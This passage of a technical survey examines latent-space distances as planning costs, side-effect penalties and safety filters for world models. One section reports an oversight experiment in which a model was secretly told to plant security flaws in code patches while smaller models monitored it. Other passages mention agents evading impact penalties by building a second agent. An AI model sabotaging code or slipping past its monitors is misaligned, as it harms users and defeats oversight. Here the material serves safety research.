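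LeWorldModel's training aims for equal variance in every direction, which whitening would otherwise have to impose afterwards. If training achieved this exactly, no single direction could dominate the distance the way brightness did in the earlier example. The linear stretch in Sommer and Schilling's theorem would also be impossible, because a linear map that keeps the variance equal in every direction can only rotate or reflect the space, which preserves distances. Yet beyond a short range, the distances are still a poor guide to how far away a goal is, so equal variance is not enough to make distances useful.

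Training may have missed its target of even variance. Maes and colleagues suspect that pictures of such a simple environment cannot easily fill 192 dimensions evenly, and Singh reports an effective dimension of 67.8 for the copy in the table. But another copy, with an effective dimension of only 18.6, had a rank correlation of 0.85 and reached 66 per cent of the goals 100 steps away, compared with 26 per cent for the first copy. The copies also differed in other ways, including how many past frames the predictor received, and each came from a single training run. These results do not prove that even variance does harm, but they give no sign that more of it would have helped.

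The regulariser cannot be the only cause either, because encoders trained without it have the same problem. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, built a graph of recorded states in which one hop is roughly one short move. For states at various distances from the goal, they took two neighbours of each state and checked whether the one nearer the goal also had the smaller latent distance to it. In a medium-sized maze, LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINOv2 were right 93 to 98 per cent of the time next to the goal. By six to nine hops away, their accuracy had fallen below 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy fell at the same rate with raw pixels as with V-JEPA 2, a large encoder trained on video.

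### Following the curve

The distance between embeddings can fail to show how far away a goal is even if the embeddings contain everything the planner needs. Singh recovered the dot's position from LeWorldModel's embeddings with a linear formula that explained 99 per cent of the variance in position. But the formula needs only two of the embeddings' 192 directions, and these supply only about 1 per cent of the squared distance if the embeddings' variance is spread evenly across directions. Nothing except the dot's position changes in TwoRoom, so the other directions must also depend on it, but their values presumably rise and fall across the room.

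You et al. describe this geometrically. They suggest that the latents lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface, called a manifold, and that the planner should measure distance along this surface instead of straight through the surrounding space. Suppose the latents for a long corridor lie on three-quarters of a circle with radius 1, and the goal is at one end. The point on the circle opposite the goal is 3.14 away along the curve and 2 away in a straight line. The far end of the corridor is 4.71 away along the curve but only 1.41 away in a straight line. An agent at the far end is in a false basin, because moving along the corridor towards the goal would at first increase its L2 cost.

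Methods for drawing two-dimensional maps of data give this idea some support. Three methods that use each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between distances on the map and real distances. Two other methods, one based on variance and one on all the straight-line distances, folded the rooms over themselves and reached only 0.52 and 0.32.

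To estimate distance along the surface, You and colleagues encode 5,000 training images and treat the embeddings v₁, v₂, … as the nodes of a graph. They join two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest, and the length of the edge is the Euclidean distance between them. D_ij is the length of the shortest path through the graph from v_i to v_j. The Neighborhood Graph Cost of a predicted latent q, for a goal latent g, is

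C(q, g) = min (‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − g‖),

where the minimum is over the four nodes v_i nearest to q and the four nodes v_j nearest to g. If q and g are already within each other's neighbourhoods, the cost is simply ‖q − g‖. The encoder, predictor and search procedure stay the same, and planning takes at most 7 per cent longer.

The table gives success rates at the greatest distances tested. The last two columns show results on a smaller set of 100 tasks, with the predictor replaced by the simulator itself, an "oracle" that makes no errors.

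| Task and steps to goal | L2 | Graph cost | L2, exact predictions | Graph cost, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 27% | 95% | 19% | 100% |
| Reacher, 100 | 81% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Cube, 100 | 35% | 51% | 38% | 74% |
| Push-T, 100 | 13% | 28% | 13% | 36% |

The graph cost kept its advantage with the oracle, so it does more than compensate for bad predictions. Giving the L2 planner four times as many candidates added at most 3.2 percentage points. In TwoRoom, exact predictions made the L2 planner slightly worse. The dot often stopped beside the doorway, where any move towards the goal first raised the L2 cost, and the learned predictor's errors may sometimes have hidden that rise.

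The graph might also have helped simply by penalizing latents unlike any training image, even if the paths through it didn't matter. You et al. tested this by keeping the nodes but replacing each D_ij with a straight-line distance. Success in TwoRoom at 75 steps fell from 95 to 41 per cent, and success on Push-T fell slightly below that of plain L2. Most of the gain therefore comes from following paths through the graph.

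This method still relies on Euclidean distance over short ranges, and one mistake can create a false shortcut. In a graph from another training run, two edges went through the wall between the rooms. The planner solved 16 per cent of the 33 tasks whose shortest path used those edges, compared with 96 per cent of the other 67. In a side-effect penalty, a false shortcut could make a serious change look small.

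### Learning the distance

Another option is to train a separate network to estimate the distance to the goal. Without changing the world model, Singh replaced the L2 cost with either the distance between positions decoded from the latents or the output of a small network trained to estimate how many frames apart two recorded images were. For goals 100 steps away, success rose from 26 per cent with the L2 cost to 88 per cent with decoded positions and 98 per cent with the learned cost.

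The learned cost predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, but straight-line distance does not account for walls. For pairs of positions equally far apart in a straight line, the learned cost was 24 per cent higher on average when the wall lay between them. Squared latent distance was 4 per cent lower for pairs separated by the wall, and decoded distance was the same whether or not the wall separated them.

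The order reversed with the weights that Maes and colleagues released, where decoded positions scored 70 per cent and a learned cost scored only 34. The predictor there was less accurate, so the planner scored imagined latents that were unlike the encoded images the network had been trained on. The network's error was 74 per cent higher on imagined latents than on real ones, compared with 3 per cent higher in the other copy. Training on both kinds of latent reduced this gap to 11 per cent, and the score of 34 was measured after that training. A designer who tests a learned penalty only on real observations could miss the same problem.

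Sommer and Schilling trained a network, called a critic, to estimate how many steps remain to a goal. It learns from recorded sequences by making its estimate for each state match one step plus its estimate for the next state. The table shows how often CEM succeeded with the L2 cost and with the critic.

| Task | LeWorldModel, L2 → critic | PLDM, L2 → critic |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84.0% → 100.0% | 93.3% → 100.0% |
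| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13.3% → 73.0% | 52.0% → 49.3% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58.0% → 77.7% | 58.7% → 69.3% |
| Reacher, loose tolerance | 98.7% → 88.0% | 96.7% → 75.3% |
| Reacher, tight tolerance | 80.3% → 63.3% | 80.0% → 56.3% |

At 100 steps in TwoRoom, the critic greatly improved planning with LeWorldModel but did not help with PLDM. It still contained useful information about PLDM's latents, because a learned planner using the same critic reached 94.0 per cent. CEM may have failed to find good sequences or chosen ones that the critic scored wrongly, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. A learned distance can also add errors of its own. On Reacher, where the L2 cost already worked well, the critic made planning worse with both world models.

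Yu and Ye train their network only to place an image closer to one recorded soon after it than to one recorded later, not to estimate the number of steps between them. Adding this network to a frozen LeWorldModel raised average success on four tasks from 32.7 to 63.0 per cent, with 0.18 million extra parameters. A three-level hierarchy of world models had a similar success rate, 61.7 per cent, with 21.6 million extra parameters.

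These figures are for a cost calculated only at the end of each imagined sequence. When Yu and Ye averaged the same distance over every imagined step, success on Cube fell to 4 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for plain LeWorldModel. The arm has to reach for a cube and grasp it before moving it, and those states can still be far from the goal by the learned measure, so the averaged cost penalised necessary preparation. Subtracting a distance penalty at every step is likely to cause a similar problem with temporary changes, such as moving a chair to clean under it.

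### The arm and the block

In manipulation tasks, the distance can be misleading even when the goal is nearby, because the robot's arm fills much more of the picture than the object it is moving. Sakib and colleagues measured this effect on nine simulated robot-arm tasks with another latent planner, JEPA-WM. Moving only the hand by 5 centimetres increased the distance to the goal 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object out of place. Even with exact predictions, the planner solved none of 72 tasks, although a linear probe could locate the object from the same embeddings. A side-effect penalty based on this distance would penalize the robot more for moving its own arm than for displacing an object.

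Sometimes the embedding also lacks the necessary detail. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) studied a cube-stacking task in which the hand has to finish within 2 centimetres of its goal position. A linear decoder recovered the hand's position from LeWorldModel with a median error of 3.2 centimetres, and from three frozen encoders with median errors between 2.1 and 4.0, though a nonlinear decoder might have done better. They then added a training loss that required the latents to contain the positions of the hand and the object. This cut the error to as little as 0.14 centimetres, but even the best version for each of four manipulation tasks raised success by only about 3 to 5 percentage points. With one frozen encoder, success fell even though the positions became easier to decode. Information that has been made easier to decode may still have little effect on the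 distance.

The Neighborhood Graph Cost also has trouble with moving objects. Sakib and colleagues tested it again on longer tasks and compared it with their own method, Graph Anchors, which directs the planner to a nearby recorded state on the way to the goal. In the "navigation" setting, a route can switch freely between recordings that contain similar images. In the "contact" setting, each switch counts three times as much as following a recorded step.

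| Planner with frozen LeWorldModel | Medium maze, 200 steps | TwoRoom, 75 steps | Push-T, 150 steps | Large maze, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 13% | 31% | 5% | 10% |
| Neighborhood Graph Cost | 100% | 99% | 11% | 24% |
| Graph Anchors, navigation | 85% | 93% | 30% | 76% |
| Graph Anchors, contact | 94% | 100% | 71% | 13% |

On Push-T, about two-thirds of the hops in the Neighborhood Graph Cost's routes moved the block more than 15 pixels with no recorded push to account for it. In the large maze, 5,000 nodes were too few, and nearly 10 per cent of the edges were false shortcuts. Graph Anchors does better on both tasks, but only if the designer chooses the right setting for each; with the contact setting, its success rate in the large maze is 13 per cent. Local similarity is therefore a good basis for distance where any small movement is possible, as in an open maze, but a weaker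 one where an object moves only when pushed.

### Distances that depend on direction

The edges of the Neighborhood Graph Cost are also symmetric, which is wrong for many physical changes. Sommer and Schilling count temporal distance as infinite if no sequence of actions leads from one state to the other. If a robot can break a vase in one step but cannot mend it, the distance is 1 from whole to broken and infinite from broken to whole, so no symmetric distance can match both.

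*Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces* (Kobanda and Radji, 2026) gives a short general proof that, when some changes are irreversible, a symmetric function E(x, y) cannot be finite exactly when y is reachable from x. For example, the robot can break the vase, so E(whole, broken) would have to be finite. By symmetry, E(broken, whole) would be finite too, which would mean that the robot could mend the vase, but it can't. The proof does not depend on the encoder or its training, so it holds regardless of the amount of data or whitening.

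A symmetric distance also causes large errors when a repair is possible but slow. Suppose breaking the vase takes one step and gluing it together takes 200. The distance must be the same in both directions, and the value that minimizes the worst-case ratio is √200, or about 14. This overestimates the steps to break the vase and underestimates the steps to repair it, each by a factor of about 14.

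With an asymmetric distance, the designer of a side-effect penalty has to choose which direction to measure. The distance from the baseline to the current state is 1 for both the broken vase and a cup that the robot has nudged one step to the left. The distance back to the baseline is still 1 for the cup but infinite for the vase, so measuring in this direction distinguishes permanent damage from a trivial change. But an infinite penalty would also rule out breaking eggs for an omelette, so the designer would need to cap it.

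Quasimetrics, which satisfy the triangle inequality but can give a different distance in each direction, are the natural functions for this. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that the smallest total penalty for getting from any state to any goal is always a quasimetric. They also proved that every quasimetric gives these smallest penalties in some environment. Restricting a network to quasimetrics therefore rules out only functions that could not have been correct.

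Their training method maximises the average distance between random pairs of states, but never lets the distance across an observed transition exceed that transition's cost. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart the objects can get. Similarly, the triangle inequality prevents the learned distance from exceeding the cost of the cheapest observed route, and the maximisation pushes it up to that limit. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results and that the data cover the environment well.

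Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to reach the top of a hill, where gravity and momentum make the distance from one state to another very different from the distance back. The quasimetric network recovered the true distances accurately, but a symmetric Euclidean distance trained with the same objective did not.

There is less evidence from planning with images. The graph cost, Singh's learned cost and the network of Yu and Ye are all symmetric, and they worked well in mazes where an agent can usually go back the way it came. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) compares symmetric and asymmetric distances more directly. It trained encoders so that either a Euclidean distance or an asymmetric one approximated the cost of reaching a goal, and the asymmetric versions did best. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns a directed cost from the number of steps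 between earlier and later images in recordings, though a recording shows only how long one agent took, not how quickly the change could have happened.

Missing data pose a particular risk for Wang and colleagues' method. Training pushes apart any two states with no observed route between them, even if a route exists but is missing from the recordings. If the recordings show a robot opening a door but never closing it, an open door could end up as far from its baseline as a broken vase.

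## Do side-effect penalties work when they are built on a learned encoder?

The best-known side-effect penalties compare what an agent can still achieve after an action with what it could have achieved otherwise. A program can calculate this difference exactly in a tiny grid world, but needs neural networks to estimate it in a larger environment. In 2020, three researchers tried estimating it this way in a game with billions of states, and used an encoder to decide what the agent should remain able to achieve.

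### What to compare with

Krakovna and colleagues use small grid worlds to show how the choice of baseline can go wrong. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer in a restaurant. When the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it.

In another, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline assumes that the agent never acts, it contains a broken vase. In what researchers call offsetting, the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because breaking it brings the room closer to the baseline.

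A stepwise baseline avoids both problems. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But comparing only the immediate states misses delayed damage, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt is still whole a moment later. Krakovna and colleagues catch this damage by comparing how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

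### What to measure

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum as soon as return is impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no further cost. Relative reachability averages over all states instead:

d_RR(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states x, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In a deterministic environment, R(s, x) is γ_r^N, where N is the smallest number of steps and γ_r is at most 1. It is 0 if the agent cannot get there at all. Taking the maximum with 0 means that the measure counts lost options and ignores new ones.

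Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces "getting to x" with any goals that the designer can write as reward functions, R₁, …, R_n. The agent's reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the task reward and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. While the agent works on its task, it has to keep its ability to pursue these auxiliary goals roughly constant, but it doesn't have to pursue them.

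Suppose a room holds ten vases, and the robot can break any of them but mend none. Ignoring the robot's position, the room has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, all reachable at the start. Breaking one vase makes half of them permanently unreachable, and breaking a second does the same to half of the rest. For AUP, suppose each auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step while one particular vase is whole. If rewards are discounted by 3 per cent per step (γ = 0.97), a goal has a value of 1/(1 − 0.97) ≈ 33.3 while its vase is whole and 0 once it is broken.

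| Distance from the original room | Added by first vase | Added by second | Added by tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of return (γ_r = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability (γ_r = 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| AUP, one goal for each vase | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| AUP, a single goal about the first vase | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |

The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, but once a robot has broken nine of ten vases, breaking the last adds almost nothing to it. AUP penalizes breaking each vase equally only if the designer writes a goal for each one, which brings back the endless list of things to protect. The hope behind AUP is that randomly chosen goals will work instead.

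### A distance between attainable values

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) write AUP's penalty as an L1 distance. The Q-values for all the goals form a vector, and the penalty is the distance between the vector for the agent's action and the vector for doing nothing. This vector serves as an embedding, but each coordinate has a definite meaning, which is how well the agent could do at one goal. If none of the goals depends on the light in the room, adjusting the blinds doesn't change the vector, even if it changes many pixels.

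The penalty still depends on the scale of each auxiliary reward, because doubling one reward doubles its Q-values and therefore its contribution to the penalty. Naiff and Goel's version divides the distance by the total size of the baseline's Q-values, which cancels the effect of doubling all the rewards together but not of doubling only one. They also think that any useful measure of impact needs some information about what people value.

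Alexander Turner, who developed AUP with colleagues, defines a more general distance in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It replaces the designer's list with a probability distribution D over goals. The attainable utility distance between two states is

d_AU(s, s′) = E |V_R(s) − V_R(s′)|,

where V_R(s) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal R starting from s, and E is the average over goals drawn from D. Turner proves that this is a true metric if D is continuous, so two different states are never at distance zero. In a deterministic environment, AUP's penalty is an estimate of λγ·d_AU, based on a sample of n goals, for the states that follow from acting and from doing nothing.

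If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that the agent can switch between in one step are less than 1 apart. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove more generally that if the agent can get from either state to the other in at most k steps, no goal's value differs between them by more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97, this limit is 8.8 for ten steps, while a permanent change can make a difference of almost 33.3.

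These limits guarantee a small penalty for easily reversible changes, but whether permanent damage gets a large one depends on the goals. According to a sampling bound in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, 185 random goals are enough to estimate the distance, scaled from 0 to 1, to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The experiment in the game mostly used one goal, which puts any two states that are equally good for that goal at distance zero.

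Because of the absolute value, AUP penalises the agent for mending a vase as much as for breaking it. The absolute value also discourages the agent from accumulating power, but Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in which the agent builds a second agent, whose abilities don't appear in the first one's Q-values. A measure that counts only losses, such as relative reachability, doesn't have this loophole. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. A robot that locks people in a room and keeps the key may lose nothing by this measure, even if the people are harmed.

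### A game with fragile patterns

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a test of side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays as it is. SafeLife adds an agent that can move and can create or destroy living cells next to it. The agent earns points for building patterns on marked cells or for removing red cells. The levels also contain green patterns, which are worth no points and often collapse if the agent disturbs them.

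The side-effect score is also a distance, but it needs no encoder. It compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the level had run for the same time without the agent. It uses the earth-mover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, which appears in bisimulation metrics. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, moving it by ten adds 0.96, and destroying it adds 1. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. Agents never receive this score during training, because the test is whether they avoid damage without explicit feedback about it.

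Earlier tests of AUP took place in grid worlds with a few dozen states, where the researchers could assign a random reward to each state. This was not feasible in SafeLife, so Turner and colleagues obtained the auxiliary goal from an encoder in three steps:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. A variational autoencoder learns to compress the game screens it sees into a single number. The researchers then freeze the encoder.
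2. The encoder's output becomes the auxiliary reward, so the auxiliary goal is to make this number as large as possible. Over the next million steps, a second network learns the Q-values for this goal, and the researchers freeze it too.
3. The agent trains on R_AUP for the remaining 3.9 million steps, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Freezing both networks keeps the penalty from drifting during the last step.

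Turner and colleagues compared AUP with four alternatives. Two were agents with no penalty, one trained with PPO and the other with DQN. The third agent had an L1 penalty, roughly the number of cells that differed from the starting state. The fourth used AUP with a random projection of the screen in place of the encoder. The percentages below are relative to the unpenalised PPO agent.

| Task | AUP | L1 penalty | AUP with random projection |
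|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy: build patterns in a static level | 27.8% of the side effects, more reward | Few side effects, less reward than AUP | Side effects similar to DQN's, reward similar to L1's |
| prune-still-easy: remove red cells from a static level | About 75% of the side effects, similar reward | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward | No better than PPO |
| append-still: build patterns among more green cells | 63% of the side effects, less reward | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward | Slightly worse than AUP on both |
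| append-spawn: build patterns while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% of the side effects, 111% of the reward | Usually no reward at all | 52% of the side effects, same reward as AUP |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lost reward in only one. The researchers tuned the settings on append-still-easy alone, so the other three tasks are a fairer test. AUP's advantage was smaller in all three. The researchers also tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on.

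The exact percentages deserve little weight. When Turner and colleagues later varied the settings on append-still-easy, the default settings produced just over half the side effects that PPO did, about twice the share in the table. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a blog post about the paper, Turner mentions large differences between sets of levels. A NeurIPS reviewer also noted that several of the main results overlapped (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, published reviews, 2020).

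### Static and changing worlds

The L1 penalty did better than AUP on side effects in prune-still-easy and append-still because both levels are static. Nothing in them changes unless the agent disturbs it, so the number of changed cells, including green cells, is close to a direct count of side effects. The penalty's weakness in these levels is that it treats all changes alike. It penalizes pushing a crate that the agent could push back as much as wedging the crate permanently in a corner. AUP penalized moving crates only slightly, which may be why its agents earned more reward.

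In append-spawn, spawners create yellow cells at random, and every new cell counts as a change from the starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley had found the same problem with their own agents, which received large penalties soon after each episode began, whatever they did. These penalties drowned out the task reward. They also found that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them run, much as the restaurant agent takes away the sushi.

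AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The yellow cells keep appearing either way, so most of their effect should cancel. This advantage comes from the baseline and requires neither an encoder nor attainable values. Since the experiment changed the baseline and the deviation measure together, it can't show how much each contributed. An L1 penalty with a stepwise baseline would have been a useful control.

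In a LessWrong discussion of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a reader suggested another control, which would drop the Q-values and penalize the latent-space distance between the encoder's outputs for the next state after acting and after doing nothing. The reader doubted that this would work, because a disturbance in SafeLife can take many steps to spread, and comparing only the next states would miss most of it. The SafeLife experiment included neither control, so it gives no direct evidence about penalties of the form λ·d(φ(s), φ(b)).

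### What did the encoder contribute?

The encoder learned to summarise pictures of the game, and nobody chose its output for any connection with green patterns. If that output tracked the amount of life on the screen, for example, the auxiliary goal would be to fill the screen with living cells. AUP would then penalise actions that changed the agent's ability to do this, so it would protect green patterns only if destroying them made the goal easier or harder to achieve.

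Turner and colleagues suggest that the result occurs because the values of different goals are correlated. An action that destroys patterns may make the agent less able to achieve many goals, so the loss can be detected using almost any one of them. This seems plausible for damage that limits the agent itself, such as a flat battery, but less plausible for a broken vase, which affects only goals that involve the vase.

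The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In its favour, the random projection nearly halved side effects in append-spawn, even though its goal was more arbitrary still. But adding goals should do no harm if values are strongly correlated, and four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than one, although AUP had needed about five in one of the small grid worlds. This surprised the researchers, who did not measure the correlations directly.

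They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task, since AUP's agents caught up with PPO quickly. More competent play might then account for some of the reduction in side effects. In append-spawn, AUP's episodes were a third shorter than PPO's, which left less time to do damage. But shorter episodes can't be the whole explanation, because in append-still AUP's episodes were about 65 per cent longer than PPO's (780 steps compared with 472) and AUP still caused fewer side effects.

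The encoder did better than the random projection except on append-spawn, and Turner and colleagues think the encoder may provide more structure. The projection is a weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen, with random weights between 0 and 1. Because all the weights are positive, it largely measures brightness. If the pixels varied independently, total brightness would account for about three-quarters of its variance. However, the paper lists a λ of 0.001 for the projection, while λ for the encoder version rose to 0.1. The two rewards also have different scales, so the comparison may partly reflect the strength of the penalty.

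Agents usually caused more side effects when the encoder's latent space had more dimensions. Turner and colleagues tried 1, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions on append-still-easy, using random weighted sums of the coordinates as auxiliary rewards. The rewards from larger spaces were also harder to learn, so the Q-values were probably less accurate. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of a larger space from the effect of less accurate Q-values.

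The results differed when every episode used a new level. A 16-dimensional encoder then showed signs of reducing side effects without lowering reward. With a one-dimensional encoder, reward fell as the number of levels grew, perhaps because a single number cannot describe so many levels. One dimension may have been enough in the other experiments only because the agents saw few levels.

An encoder can also miss something important. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a reader worried that an autoencoder would overlook small but serious changes, such as one person in a crowd dying. Turner replied that physical distance would probably be a bigger problem, since damage a mile away might not affect any of the agent's auxiliary values. In his own post, Turner was pleased that AUP had scaled up with less engineering than he expected, but he remained "somewhat pessimistic" about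 using impact penalties directly on artificial general intelligence.

### Overseers instead of an encoder

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's L1 distance but remove the encoder. Each coordinate is a score from an overseer, such as a small language model that reviews a proposed action. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), needs no training. It chooses whichever candidate action has the highest

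U(s, a) − λ·Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is the main agent's own rating of the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action.

CCO also adjusts the weight λ automatically, changing it to λ + η(ℓ − α) after each decision, where ℓ is the harm done (from 0 to 1), α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so one harmful action in twenty keeps λ steady. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm cannot exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless, that every other action has a positive penalty, and that the controller receives the true value of ℓ after each decision.

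Their main experiment used 300 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, one each at low, medium and high effort. In about half of the tasks, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch, given alongside four random files from the project. The low-effort patch was the baseline.

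| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Tasks solved | Tasks solved by a weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0.0% | 12.0% | – |
| CCO, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| CCO, α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CCO, α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

CCO stayed close to its targets. In a separate test, it adapted quickly when the share of tasks attacked with a secret instruction jumped from 20 to 80 per cent. The target in that test was 5 per cent, and 6.1 per cent of CCO's choices contained a flaw, compared with 18.2 per cent for an adaptive majority vote among the overseers.

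Meeting the target is weak evidence that the distance tracks harm, because the controller would raise λ until harm was rare even if the overseers' scores were random. A better test is how much useful work remains. The last column gives the expected result of choosing between the high-effort and low-effort patches by flipping a coin weighted to produce the same rate of flaws. CCO solved only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points more than this, or about one to four tasks out of 300. However, weighting the coin requires knowing in advance how common the flaws are, which CCO does not require.

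The absolute value in the penalty may be part of the problem. If the overseers find a thorough patch cleaner than the low-effort one, its penalty rises just as it would if they found it suspicious.

Overman and Bayati also tested CCO on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. In one game, with α = 0.15, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, while the reward stayed about the same. In the other, with α = 0.10, the rate fell from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent, and the reward fell from 435 to 332. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations according to the same model that measured the harm, so it was safe by construction.

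CCO was compared directly with AUP in a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both methods used the same Q-values, but AUP's λ was fixed. When they harmed animals on about the same share of steps (22.9 per cent for CCO and 22.5 for AUP), CCO earned a reward of 70 and AUP earned 62. These percentages don't reflect how many animals were harmed in each step. In two example runs, CCO caused less harm than AUP in summer (61 compared with 88) but more in winter (55 compared with 19), and slightly more in total. Because CCO's λ rises only after harm has occurred, Overman and Bayati consider CCO less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

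## Can an unsafe region be marked out in a latent space?

A penalty still lets an agent cause damage when the task reward is larger than the penalty. For outcomes that are unacceptable whatever the reward, a designer can instead forbid a region of the latent space and have a safety filter override any action that leads there. If the designer defines this region by distance, an error in the distance puts its boundary in the wrong place.

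### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of sweets. Writing equations for a soft bag and its contents is very hard, but anyone can see from a picture whether sweets have spilled. The filter has four parts:

- A world model predicts the next latent for each possible action.
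- A failure measure ℓ(z) is negative if the latent z shows a spill and positive if it does not.
- A value function V(z) gives the lowest value that ℓ will reach from z onwards if the robot does its best to avoid failure.
- A fallback policy picks the actions that keep this lowest value as high as possible.

The value function satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′_a) },

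where z′_a is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. In words, the worst moment still to come is either the present one or the worst moment that follows the best available action, whichever is worse. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, so many good moments can make up for a bad one. Here the minimum keeps only the worst.

Suppose ℓ is 1 for an upright vase, 0.4 for a vase tipping past its balance point and −1 for a broken vase. Once the vase is tipping, it will break whatever the robot does, so V = min(0.4, −1) = −1 even though it hasn't broken yet. For the upright vase, V is 1 because the robot can leave it alone. The filter lets the robot continue its task while V at the predicted next latent stays above a small threshold. Otherwise it switches to the fallback policy, which blocks the push that would tip the vase.

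In practice, a network learns V from futures imagined by the world model, using a slightly different equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′_a) }, with γ just below 1.

The change gives the equation a single solution. Without it, the equation for the upright vase is V = min(1, max(−1, V)), which holds for any V from −1 to 1.

In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed run, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure measure turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. With the real bag, the filter reduced spills by 64 per cent for a robot that had learned a bad grip.

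Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfectly computed filter protects the robot only "in its representation of the world". When they trained a world model for a simulated car on recordings without right turns, the filter classified positions as unsafe if the car could avoid a crash only by turning right.

### A region defined by a picture

The failure measure for the bag was a classifier trained on labelled images of spills, so a new prohibition would need new labels and more training. In AnySafe, Agrawal and colleagues replace the classifier with a distance, ℓ(z) = −sim(z, z_c), where z_c is the embedding of a picture of what to avoid. V then measures how similar the robot's situation will become to the picture even if it does all it can to avoid this. This is the opposite of using latent distance as a planning cost, where the robot tries to get close to a picture.

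Any recorded image can serve as the forbidden image during training, so one network can handle many prohibitions. The user can also change the threshold δ without retraining, because subtracting δ from ℓ lowers every term in the Bellman equation, and therefore V, by exactly δ.

In a simulated test, a car drove at constant speed and could only steer. A picture showed the car at a spot, and the car had to stay at least 0.5 metres from that spot. This problem is simple enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could check the filter's classifications for 50 pictures. They also ran the fallback policy from 250 starting states where the car could avoid failure.

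| Similarity based on | Unsafe states passed as safe | Safe states recognised | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw latents | 48.0% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
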